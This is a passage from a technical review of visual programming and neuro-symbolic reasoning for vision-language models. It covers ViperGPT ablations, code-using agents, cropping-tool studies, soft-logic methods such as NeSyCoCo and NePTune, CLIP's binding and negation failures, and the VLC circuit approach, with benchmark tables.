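Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept on average 84 per cent of its performance on free-answer questions and 87 per cent on multiple choice. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that having many modules makes the system robust, since others can stand in for the missing one. Under the usual scoring, however, removing BLIP-2 cut the score from 37.2 to 7.7 on OK-VQA and from 39.5 to 4.9 on A-OKVQA. The manual check covered answers from the full ViperGPT but not from this reduced version, so a lenient judge may have inflated the 84 per cent.

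With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT achieved 95 per cent of the full system's performance on free answers and 122 per cent on multiple choice. The other modules therefore added little on free answers and lowered performance on multiple choice. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that the BLIP-2-only version often passes the question straight to BLIP-2, in which case the program does no symbolic reasoning.

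The full ViperGPT clearly beat BLIP-2 in one column, scoring 52.9 against 26.2 on A-OKVQA with choices. Each question has four choices, so BLIP-2 did barely better than guessing, although it scored 63.5 on the same benchmark without choices. The answer format probably explains BLIP-2's low score, since BLIP-2 alone had to pick the choice whose text it rated most probable, while ViperGPT used a language model to match its answer to the nearest choice.

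### Steps in English, and programs that crash

In the plain-language system, a language model writes one follow-up question at a time, BLIP-2 answers it, and the language model then either writes another or gives a final answer. For example, when the question is whether the food a woman is preparing has been fried, the language model first writes a question about what is in the image, and BLIP-2 answers that someone is making a salad. The next question is whether the lettuce has been fried. BLIP-2 answers "no", and the language model gives "no" as its final answer.

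On free answers, this system kept 92 per cent of the performance of ViperGPT with only BLIP-2. On multiple choice, it was better by 4 points on A-OKVQA and 17 on ScienceQA. Writing the steps in English has the advantage that each question can depend on the last answer, whereas ViperGPT has to plan every branch before the image is processed. The drawback is that no exact executor does the counting and comparing.

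Some of ViperGPT's programs also crashed. With all modules available, the crash rate was 1 or 2 per cent on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, and 4 per cent on A-OKVQA. On multiple-choice questions, it was 12 per cent on A-OKVQA and 18 per cent on ScienceQA, and another 1 and 3 per cent of programs, respectively, weren't valid Python. About a fifth of the ScienceQA crashes happened because the program tried to read a list item that didn't exist, as when it takes the first result of a search that found nothing. Programs that ran to the end could still be incorrect.

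Example programs for the task didn't reliably help either. In the version with only BLIP-2, they raised scores by about 2 points on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, which have the kind of questions ViperGPT was built around, but lowered the score by 11 points on A-OKVQA with free-form answers.

The study gives strong evidence that BLIP-2 accounted for most of ViperGPT's performance on these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about programs in general, because the benchmarks require little exact execution. A program did help on the longer CLEVR questions that Stein and colleagues used.

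### Models that look, write code and look again

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on the original design by having DeepSeek-V3, a newer language model, write VisProg's programs and then training the visual models inside them. Training starts with programs that call a visual model once and works up to programs with four calls, much as NS-CL's lessons grew longer.

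The larger AI companies instead gave one model all the jobs. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how the models o3 and o4-mini crop, zoom and rotate an image while they reason, without calling separate specialised models. Doshi's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes a loop in which Google's model makes a plan, writes and runs Python that crops, marks or measures the image, looks at the result, and then continues or answers.

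ViperGPT's program can't react to an empty list unless Codex planned for one, but a model in this loop can see that a crop has missed its target and try again. It can still make recognition errors. In one of Google's examples, Gemini counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each. This prevents it from counting a finger twice or losing its place, but it won't box or count a finger it overlooks.

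Code is also more flexible than a fixed list of tools. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports that renaming a tool, for example from "crop" to "zoomin", can require retraining a model that learned to use it. Python already has names for almost every image operation, and a model has seen them many times.

### When code beats looking

*Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can use code. It can crop or brighten the image to see it better and then answer in words, or it can write a program that computes the answer, which the model only copies out. The paper's benchmark tests the second use with 30 kinds of task, such as finding by how many pixels someone has shifted a photograph. The images contain all the information needed, but the answers have to be more precise than anyone can judge by eye.

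Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna scored 25.0 per cent with its reasoning mode on. With a Python interpreter it scored 43.0. Yang and colleagues then let the model study its failed programs on 60 practice examples per task and write itself short notes, which raised the score to 66.6. The effect varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Reasoning without tools | Python | Python with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
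| Measure the spacing of a striped pattern | 24 | 92 | 92 |
| Locate the brightest blob | 13 | 81 | 81 |
| Spot the anomaly in a grid | 72 | 63 | 69 |
| Reassemble a jigsaw | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| All 30 tasks | 25.0 | 43.0 | 66.6 |

Code helped most where a standard formula gives the answer, but on the anomaly task the model did better by looking. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yang and colleagues switched the reasoning mode off whenever the model could use Python. They also removed every example that a person could guess by eye, so the benchmark shows what code can do for questions of this kind but not how often such questions come up.

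The model's programs often followed the right procedure but got a detail wrong. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which cannot be negative, so subtracting 20 from 10 gives 246 instead of −10. A program with this mistake runs without an error and returns a wrong number. Small models benefited least from the Python interpreter. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 10.6 per cent with reasoning alone and 11.1 per cent with Python, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.4 per cent with reasoning alone and 32.6 per cent with Python.

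*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether running code can make up for poor observation. Three coding agents, models that write and run code on their own over many steps, each received 85 visual puzzles. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, solved 50.6 per cent with Fable 5 and 24.7 per cent with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's Codex agent, which shares its name with the older model behind ViperGPT, solved 37.6 per cent. The best model without tools solved 10.6 per cent. The agents did best on puzzles they could solve by cutting out a template and measuring. On 25 puzzles that require following a path step by step, they solved 1, 3 and 10, and none counted a set of tangled loops correctly. A few lines of code can easily count connected regions, but loops that cross form a single region.

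Specialised models can also still help. *InSight-o3* (2025) pairs a general model with a separate agent that only searches images, a division of labour similar to ViperGPT's. This raised GPT-5-mini's score from 39.0 to 61.5 per cent on a test that involves reading maps and comparing charts. In *ToolVision* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned when to call visual tools, and its average error in counting objects fell from 44.7 to 11.6.

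### When it adds little or hurts

OpenAI reports that its 2025 models score 95.7 per cent on V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, and Google reports that running code improves Gemini 3 Flash's results by 5 to 10 per cent on most vision benchmarks. Independent tests find gains of similar size for large commercial models. On *VTC-Bench* (2026), which requires chains of image operations, GPT-5.2 improved by 8.53 per cent with code, while open models often gained little. Yang and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could solve 93 to 96 per cent of the same problems without tools as they had solved with them.

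Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models that crop and zoom, and compared each with the same model answering directly. The difference ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3, depending on the model and the test. To find out whether the crops mattered, they secretly replaced each one with a random piece of the same photograph. These are the results on V\*:

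| Model | Direct answer | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

Crops had no influence on DeepEyes's accuracy, since it answered just as well when they showed the wrong place. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did use their crops, and their accuracy fell steeply when the crops were wrong. Part of that fall came about because both models often noticed that a crop wasn't what they had asked for and kept requesting new ones until they ran out of attempts. Even Qwen3-VL-8B made good use of its crops in only 21 per cent of its attempts, which produced all of its gain. In 71 per cent, either the model was almost certain of the answer before it cropped anything or the crops gave it almost no information. Wang and colleagues couldn't run the same analysis on OpenAI's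 models, which don't expose the necessary data, and they tested no tool other than cropping.

Describing a tool to a model can lower its score even if the model never uses the tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL, which had never trained with a cropping tool, scored 48.4 per cent without it and 42.2 with it. The score fell by almost the same amount when the prompt described the tool but forbade its use. Qwen3-VL, whose developers had trained it to crop, rose from 53.0 to 61.2 with the tool.

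Ma and colleagues then trained both models to use the tool, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but over 70 per cent of the change also appeared when they took the tool away, so most of what the models learned was to see or reason better in general. ToolVision's counting result may also partly reflect general improvement, because it compares a trained model with its untrained starting point. Ma and colleagues also looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training. Of 99 failures in which it cropped the image, it cropped the wrong place in 52 and misread a crop that showed the answer in 37. Both errors are similar to the missed muffin, and the model still makes them even though it can look at the image twice.

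### Is this still neuro-symbolic?

Gupta and Kembhavi rightly call VisProg neuro-symbolic. The label fits newer systems less well, and it is more useful to distinguish systems by what their code works on and what produces the answer.

| System | What the code works on | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | scores for named concepts | the executor |
| ViperGPT | objects and properties that pretrained models report | usually the program |
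| Cropping and zooming | pieces of the image | the VLM, in words |
| Yang and colleagues' programs | raw pixel values | the program |

When a model uses code to crop an image and then answers in words, the code helps it perceive the image, but the reasoning happens inside the network, as in any end-to-end model. A list of crops doesn't show how the model got from them to the answer. DeepEyes's crops would even mislead a reader who took them as the reasons for its answer.

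The programs that Yang and colleagues study are fully symbolic, since changing a line changes the answer, but they often contain no visual concepts. A program that measures the shift between two halves of a photograph does not need "red", "cube" or "left of", so nothing in it requires grounding. The neural part now chooses the algorithm instead of recognising objects.

Coding agents combine looking at an image with calculating from it. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) analyses 1,500 records of commercial agents working on visual tasks. Claude Code looked at the image 2.8 times per task on average, measured pixels 3.3 times, and checked the picture its program produced in 94.0 per cent of tasks. Codex relied more on its first look and checked in only 13.8 per cent. Such agents recognise things partly by calculating and check their calculations partly by looking, so an observer can no longer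 tell where recognition ends and logic begins.

This flexibility makes such a system harder to verify. NS-CL uses the same thirteen operations for every question, so a person needs to check them only once. An agent writes new code each time, and any of it could contain a mistake like the missing minus sign.

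## NeSyCoCo and NePTune: logic computed on a pretrained model's scores

With a threshold of 0.5, ViperGPT's detector discards both a muffin that scores 0.49 and a smudge that scores 0.01. Soft logic postpones the decision to keep or discard an object by computing "and", "or" and "not" on the scores themselves, as NS-CL does with its soft mask. NeSyCoCo and its successor NePTune, both from Parisa Kordjamshidi's group at Michigan State University, apply soft logic in programs that a language model writes.

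### Two rules for "and"

The min/max rule takes the smaller of two scores for "and" and the larger for "or". The product rule multiplies scores a and b for "and", and uses a + b − ab for "or". Under both rules, "not" is 1 − a. In an invented example, a user asks for the red cube in a scene with two objects. Object A scores 0.90 for red and 0.48 for cube, and object B scores 0.60 for both.

| Expression | Min/max, A | Min/max, B | Product, A | Product, B |
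|---|---|---|---|---|
| red and cube | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| red or cube | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| red and not cube | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A threshold of 0.5 would rule out A, because its score for cube is just below 0.5. The min/max rule also picks B, because B's weakest score is higher than A's. The product rule picks A, because its strong score for red makes up for its middling score for cube.

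If the scores are true probabilities and the judgements are independent, the product is exactly the probability that both hold. But many judgements aren't independent. "Red" and "crimson" are almost the same judgement, so if each scores 0.7, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty twice and gives 0.49, while the minimum stays at 0.7. Both rules give the wrong score for a contradiction. If an object scores 0.5 for red, "red and not red" should score 0, but min/max gives 0.5 and the product gives 0.25.

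The minimum and the product give increasingly different scores as descriptions get longer. With ten conditions, for example, one object might score 0.60 on the first and 0.99 on the other nine, while a second object scores 0.61 on all ten. The minimum ranks the second object higher, 0.61 to 0.60, although every one of its conditions is in doubt. The product ranks the first higher, 0.55 to 0.007. But the product of ten scores of 0.9 is only 0.35, which is far too low if the ten judgements tend to be right or wrong together.

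Both rules also assume that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the objects that score 0.8 for red are red. Suppose a recogniser never gives more than 0.6 for red, even to clearly red objects, while its cube scores go up to 0.99. For anything roughly cube-shaped, the minimum is then the red score, so it hardly matters how cube-like the object is. If all the red scores are too low by the same factor, the product still ranks objects in the same order, but the low scores distort any count or threshold based on it.

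### LEFT, the forerunner

Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *What's Left?*, let a language model choose the predicates. Their system, LEFT, has GPT-3.5 translate a question into first-order logic, the notation with "there is" and "for all". "How many objects are left of the sphere?" becomes roughly

```
count(x, left(x, iota(y, sphere(y))))
```

where `iota` picks out the object that fits a description. For each new concept name in the programs, LEFT creates a small neural network. It trains these networks on answers alone, because its executor passes the error back as NS-CL's does.

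LEFT's scores are logits, raw numbers that are positive for "probably yes" and negative for "probably no". In an example by Hsu and colleagues, three objects have logits of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.8 for "sphere". The softmax function turns these into weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 1. To count objects, LEFT converts each logit to a probability and adds the probabilities, so logits of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.1 give 0.69 + 0.80 + 0.89 = 2.38, which rounds to 2. Counting the positive logits would give 3.

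The examples in LEFT's prompt mention only everyday things such as cats and apples, so the same executor also works on 3D scans of rooms, recordings of human movement and a robot arm. LEFT scored 99.6 per cent on CLEVR. With a tenth of the training data it scored 94.1 per cent, about five points behind NS-CL but far ahead of MAC. Hsu and colleagues attribute NS-CL's lead to facts that people built into it, such as that an object has only one colour.

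They also tested LEFT, without retraining, on three new tasks with 100 questions each. One asks for an object by description, one for four objects that together meet a list of conditions, and one for an object that fits a gap in a grid described in words. LEFT scored 94, 75 and 87 per cent, and 100, 92 and 100 per cent when given correct programs. GPT-3.5's mistakes therefore lowered its scores by 6 to 17 points. LEFT can detect a program with a syntax error and ask for another, but it cannot detect one that runs but means the wrong thing.

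LEFT can add words to its vocabulary only during training, so a word that first appears at test time has no trained network. It also treats "front" and "in front of" as separate concepts that share nothing. Hsu and colleagues suspect that this is partly why LEFT scored 69.8 per cent on freely written questions about CLEVR images, compared with 81.7 per cent for the end-to-end model MDETR.

### NeSyCoCo: one network for every word

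NeSyCoCo replaces LEFT's many networks with a single one that takes the object's vector and a vector for the word. The word vectors come from GloVe, a published collection computed from which words appear near one another in text. The vectors for "huge" and "large" are close, so a network that has learned to score "large" should give similar scores for "huge" without having been trained on that word.

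*NeSyCoCo* tests this by swapping words in CLEVR's programs for synonyms. With one word changed, NeSyCoCo scored 92.1 per cent and LEFT 81.9. With every listed word changed, they scored 73.4 and 49.5. The method worked better for some words than others. Across CLEVR's objects, the scores for "huge" correlated at 0.97 with those for "large", and the scores for "little" at 0.91 with those for "small". The correlation was only −0.02 for "ball" and "sphere", 0.06 for "box" and "cube", and 0.05 for "mustard" and "yellow". GloVe probably places "ball" among the sports words.

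LEFT is a weak baseline in this test because it has to start from a random network for each new word. The test also changes the words after the language model has finished. In practice, the language model could have written "sphere" for "ball", and LEFT's prompt already instructs it to merge such variants where it can.

The second change is to the logic. According to *NeSyCoCo*, LEFT's logits have very different ranges for different concepts, so "red" often gets too little weight in "red and rubber". NeSyCoCo maps every score to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores instead of taking their minimum. The mapping alone would have changed little, because it preserves the order of the scores and the minimum would still pick the same one. But it makes multiplication possible, and multiplying lets training correct all the concepts in a description at once.

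NeSyCoCo also changes `iota` to subtract the lowest score and divide by the range, so the best match always gets 1 and the worst 0. That suits CLEVR, where "the red cube" always exists. In a photograph with no red cube, scores of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 would become 1, 0.25 and 0, and the program would treat the highest-scoring object as the red cube.

The clearest evidence for the new operators comes from ReaSCAN, a test of finding the object that a command refers to in a small 2D grid world. The test includes combinations that did not appear in training.

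| System | Average accuracy on ReaSCAN |
|---|---|
| Best earlier end-to-end model | 85.2 |
| LEFT | 92.3 |
| LEFT with a grammatical analysis added to the prompt | 92.5 |
| The same, with NeSyCoCo's operators | 96.5 |
| The same, with word vectors (full NeSyCoCo) | 97.5 |

Better rules for combining scores accounted for four of the five points gained, but the comparison changes all the operators at once, so it can't separate the effect of the product from that of the new `iota`. Most of the remaining errors involved size. Whether a circle is small depends on the other circles, but NeSyCoCo scores "small" for each object separately.

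On the CLEVR test that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, the gain almost disappeared. NeSyCoCo fell from 99.6 to 78.8 per cent, and both LEFT and MDETR fell to 76.2. *NeSyCoCo* presents this as strong generalisation, but the 21-point drop suggests that its recogniser confuses colour with shape, as NS-VQA's did, which an improved "and" does not fix.

### NePTune: asking a VLM for every score

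LEFT and NeSyCoCo both train their recognisers on the task's own images. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, get the scores from a pretrained text-generating VLM instead. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a Python program and lists the objects the question mentions. The detector Grounding DINO finds boxes for them. For each box, NePTune draws a red outline on the image and asks, for example, "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?" It reads the logits the VLM assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and computes

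score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Logits of 4 and 1 give a softmax probability of 0.95 for the first. For relations, NePTune outlines a second object in green and scores every pair, so it computes a hundred scores per relation for ten objects.

One of the questions Kamali and Kordjamshidi use as an example is whether there is a brown object behind every red sphere. In soft logic, "if P then Q" is the larger of 1 − P and Q, and "every" is a minimum. With invented scores:

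| Object | Red sphere | Something brown behind it | If red sphere, then brown behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sphere | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| blue cube | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| orange ball | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The answer is the lowest value in the last column, 0.60, which is a weak yes. If the VLM had given the orange ball 0.70 for "red sphere", the last column would contain 0.30 and the answer would be no.

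The program around these soft operators is ordinary Python, with loops, conditions and questions that return a word instead of a score. NePTune's operators go back to the minimum and softmax, which NeSyCoCo had dropped a year earlier, so even one research group hasn't settled on a rule. Softmax suits logits better than scores between 0 and 1. The published list of operators applies it to such scores, which turns 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.55, 0.22 and 0.22 and makes a clear choice much less certain.

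The next table compares NePTune with its underlying VLM, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, when that model answers directly. The "trained" column gives the better score of LEFT and NeSyCoCo in Kamali and Kordjamshidi's own comparison.

| Test | Trained on CLEVR | VLM directly | NePTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| CLEVR images, freely written questions | 56.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
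| Find the described object (CLEVR) | 94 | 27 | 91 |
| Find four objects that meet a list of conditions | 94 | 52 | 60 |
| Fill a gap in a described grid | 87 | 47 | 80 |
| Find the described object (photographs) | – | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Find the described object (scenes from a video game) | – | 7.0 | 69.7 |

On CLEVR the gain came from counting accuracy, which rose from 74.6 to 87.1 per cent, while accuracy on questions that compare two objects' attributes fell from 98.6 to 91.9 per cent. ViperGPT, which also needs no training, scored 36.1 per cent overall.

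On freely written questions, swapping trained concepts for VLM scores added 12 points, and moving from pure logic to Python added another 19. Part of that second gain is simply that the programs ran. Only 64 per cent of LEFT's logic programs and 70 per cent of NeSyCoCo's executed without an error, against 97 per cent of NePTune's. (LEFT's 56.7 is also 13 points below the figure that Hsu and colleagues report for it.)

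The large gains on finding objects may not all come from the logic. When the VLM answers directly, it has to write the coordinates of a box, and its score of 7 per cent suggests that it couldn't do this at all for video-game images. NePTune only has to choose among boxes supplied by a detector. Letting the VLM choose from the same boxes would have been a fairer test of the logic. Kamali and Kordjamshidi report that NePTune's average gain for this VLM is 28.7 points; without the described-object tests on CLEVR and the video game, it is 11.3.

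### Are the scores good predicates?

Kamali and Kordjamshidi checked the individual judgements against scene descriptions. InternVL2.5 reached an F1 score of 0.95 on CLEVR's concepts and 0.90 on photographs. On CLEVR it was almost perfect on colour, shape and material, and weaker on "behind" (0.87) and "same colour" (0.84). On photographs, "on" scored 0.70 and "in" only 0.50, though the sample had 1,000 questions, with few for any one word. F1 measures only whether a score falls on the correct side of the threshold. A VLM that gives 0.99 to everything it accepts, rightly or wrongly, can have an excellent F1 even though its scores are useless for comparing how uncertain its judgements are.

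Scoring models had much more trouble. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), CLIP chose among five labels for simple rendered scenes. With one object, it was right 92.4 per cent of the time on the harder set of combinations. With two, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the labels included mismatches like "yellow cube" and "red sphere", and accuracy fell to 31.4 per cent. That is about what it would get by ruling out the labels that mention something absent and guessing among the other three. CLIP recognised the colours and shapes but not which belonged to which, a failure known as the binding problem.

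CLIP did even worse on relations. It had to choose between captions such as "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube", and it scored zero on images of a cylinder in front of a cube. In every error, the caption it chose named the right two shapes but had either their order or the relation wrong. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 50 per cent on the training combinations but left it at zero on new ones.

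Two papers from 2026 locate the fault more precisely. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* finds that the single vector summarising an image holds less than half of the information about which feature belongs to which object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that CLIP encodes the objects, but that its way of combining concepts into objects is too complicated to generalise to new combinations. Small models of the same general type, trained from scratch on sufficiently varied scenes, learned a simpler way that did generalise.

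Text-generating VLMs are much better at matching attributes to the right objects, though not reliably. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 photographs with three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked about the objects' colours and positions. They counted how often a wrong answer was the colour or position of another of these objects.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers taken from another object |
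|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 |

About 80 per cent of these mix-ups involved a neighbouring object. Cropping the photograph to the right object, which isolates it as a neuro-symbolic system would, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 20 points but left Gemini's unchanged and lowered Qwen3-VL-Plus's by 2.4 points. Even with a tight crop, no model named the colour correctly more than 72 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements over colour names, but the rest are misrecognitions, which no way of combining scores can correct.

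Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, had more success by training VLMs to handle objects one at a time, writing down each object's coordinates as they go. They report that this eliminated binding errors.

### "Not" needs a midpoint

Negation is the strongest case for computing a logical operation outside the model. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) gave CLIP four captions for each photograph. CLIP chose the correct caption 69.1 per cent of the time when it was positive. When the correct caption only said that something was absent, as in "no tennis racket is present", CLIP chose it 6.8 per cent of the time, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Asked for a kitchen with no toaster, CLIP tends to favour kitchens with toasters. Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this affirmation bias in *Disparities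 In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*. They found that a proposed correction helped some of the seven languages they tested much more than others.

The repair is to score the positive claim and reverse it afterwards. The soft "not", 1 − a, does this only if 0.5 is the point between absent and present, and CLIP's similarities have no such midpoint. Pokhrel and colleagues therefore estimate a reference value c from other images and reflect the score around it:

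score for "no chair" = 2c − score for "chair"

If the midpoint c is 0.22, a chair score of 0.28 gives 0.16 for "no chair", and a table score of 0.18 gives 0.26 for "no table", so "no table" scores higher. Combining this with separate handling of captions that mix positive and negative claims raised one version of CLIP from 24.8 to 82.4 per cent. The best results also used the competing captions to set the midpoint, which a system judging a single statement can't do. The method relies on evidence that an object is present, so it can't evaluate "a skier not looking at the camera".

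Text-generating VLMs have a milder form of the problem. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report scores between 51.0 and 73.2 per cent on negated questions for five open models. Telling the models to drop the "not", answer the positive question and then choose the other answer helped the InternVL3 models but hurt the Qwen3-VL models, the smallest of which fell from 51.0 to 29.8 per cent. An executor reverses a score the same way every time, but it depends on the language model detecting the negation. GPT-4o scored only 56.6 per cent when the questions implied a negation without words such as "not" or "without".

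### Repairing the combination, repairing the score

Kamali and Kordjamshidi also ran NePTune with correct programs, which separates errors in the programs from errors in the VLM's judgements. It found the described CLEVR object and filled the grid 99 per cent of the time on each task. On these tasks the VLM could make the individual judgements and failed only at combining them, and the logic fixed nearly all of those failures.

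On the puzzles with four objects, correct programs raised NePTune only from 60 to 65 per cent, while NeSyCoCo's trained concepts reached 95. One of these puzzles contains ten conditions on attributes and three on relations. A system that got each of the thirteen right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get all of them right 51 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent each, it would get all of them right 94 per cent of the time. The "there is" operator makes errors more likely, because it takes the highest score over thousands of possible choices of four objects, and one wrong choice with no low scores is enough for a false yes.

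A logical layer can lower accuracy. Qwen2-VL answered 93.6 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly by itself and 82.6 per cent inside NePTune. Its F1 score for "same size" was only 0.60, and its accuracy on questions that compare attributes fell by 21 points. Qwen2-VL could make these comparisons when it processed the whole scene, but NePTune relied instead on its answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, which were less accurate.

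Logic alone can't correct a wrong score, so NePTune also uses other methods. For common spatial relations such as "left" and "behind", it calculates the answer from the boxes' positions and an estimate of depth instead of using the VLM. It can also train the VLM through the program. With 1,000 examples from the video game, a version with 1 billion parameters rose from 34.9 to 69.9 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same VLM reached 32.6 per cent. Because this training is supervised only by the final answers, it makes reasoning shortcuts possible again.

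The third is an optional check in which NePTune shows the VLM both the VLM's own answer and the program's, and asks which fits the description better. On photographs, where the logic alone did worse than the VLM, this check raised accuracy from 71.6 to 78.1 per cent, two points above the VLM by itself. With Qwen2-VL, the check gave 80.9 per cent, slightly below the 81.1 per cent the VLM reached without a program.

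## VLC: an exact rule over what a vision-language model sees

When NePTune answers wrongly, the fault may lie in the language model's program or in the VLM's scores. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *VLC*, removed one of these possibilities by supplying the rule themselves. They used three deductive tasks:

- Sum: the image shows two rows of handwritten digits, each row is a number, and the answer is the sum of the two numbers.
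- XOR: the image shows a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd.
- Shape rule: the image shows squares, triangles and circles in red, yellow and blue, and the answer is "true" if all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

Each task comes in versions with three, five and seven objects. For sums, this is the number of digits per row, so the largest images contain fourteen digits. Chen and colleagues generated the images with rsbench, a suite built to study reasoning shortcuts. They trained models on 10,000 images of the three-object version only, then tested them on all three sizes. The rule is the same at every size, so a model that has learned it should lose accuracy only where the larger images are harder to read.

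### From a list of digits to a circuit

VLC, short for Vision-Language Circuit, first prompts a VLM to identify what the image contains. For XOR, the prompt describes the image as three handwritten binary digits and, after five worked examples, instructs the VLM to identify them. It doesn't mention the rule. For an image of 1, 0 and 0, the VLM should output the list 1, 0, 0.

That list then goes into a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. For three digits n₁, n₂ and n₃, the rule consists of two formulas:

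z = (n₁ ∧ ¬n₂) ∨ (¬n₁ ∧ n₂)

Y = (z ∧ ¬n₃) ∨ (¬z ∧ n₃)

The first formula makes z true if the first two digits differ. The second makes the answer Y true if z differs from the third digit. For the digits 1, 0 and 0, z and Y are both true.

The shape rule has one condition for each pair of objects, which is that their shapes s differ or their colours c match:

Y = (s₁ ≠ s₂ ∨ c₁ = c₂) ∧ (s₁ ≠ s₃ ∨ c₁ = c₃) ∧ (s₂ ≠ s₃ ∨ c₂ = c₃)

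Three objects form three pairs and seven objects form 21, so the circuit grows with the number of objects in the image. For sums, the formulas add the two numbers in binary, column by column with carries.

A compiler turns the formulas into a sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit. Such circuits are most useful when each input has a probability, because they can compute the probability of the answer without listing every combination of inputs. VLC's VLM outputs only one value per digit, so any exact program would work as well. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the XOR circuit with a short Python program, and accuracy was nearly identical. Their experiments therefore test the value of an exact rule, whether it is written as a circuit or as ordinary code.

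### Three objects in training, seven in the test

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM in every system they compared. The baselines included the VLM answering directly after five examples, the same VLM fine-tuned on images paired with answers, and ViperGPT with programs written by GPT-4o.

The last rival was Prism, in which a VLM describes the image in words and a separate language model answers from the description. Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) designed it to find out whether a VLM fails at perception or at reasoning, and tested it on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered without the image. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, the small LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 33.1 to 38.1 per cent, but the larger InternVL-Chat-v1.5 fell from 57.1 to 48.3. With GPT-4o in both roles, Prism scored 61 per cent, against 61.6 when GPT-4o answered directly. An outside reasoner thus helps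 a VLM whose own language model is weak, but can hurt one whose language model is strong. In their version of Prism, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoner, a language model no larger than the VLM.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three, five and seven objects.

| System | Sum 3 | Sum 5 | Sum 7 | XOR 3 | XOR 5 | XOR 7 | Shape 3 | Shape 5 | Shape 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
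| VLM directly | 26.99 | 6.95 | 1.85 | 71.73 | 49.51 | 50.05 | 65.05 | 62.11 | 66.60 |
| VLM fine-tuned on answers | 79.65 | 2.53 | 1.35 | 99.83 | 46.55 | 51.95 | 99.97 | 64.28 | 57.76 |
| Prism | 50.22 | 46.21 | 30.69 | 51.06 | 50.19 | 50.53 | 58.30 | 55.06 | 56.35 |
| ViperGPT | 19.71 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 85.66 | 45.36 | 42.74 | 96.56 | 91.18 | 84.70 |
| VLC | 54.62 | 57.79 | 52.06 | 97.37 | 72.78 | 60.31 | 95.97 | 89.97 | 92.21 |

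Guessing scores 50 per cent on XOR, so the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from almost perfect at three digits to chance level at five and seven. On the shape rule with seven objects, it did worse than before fine-tuning. The chance score for that rule is less clear because it depends on the share of test images that obey the rule. If the shapes and colours were drawn independently at random, only about 1 per cent of seven-object images would obey it, and a system that always answered "false" would score 99 per cent. The scores in the table suggest a more even mix of images that obey the rule and images that break it.

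Three binary digits have only eight combinations, so a model can learn the eight answers without learning anything that applies to a fourth digit, even though the prompt stated the rule in words.

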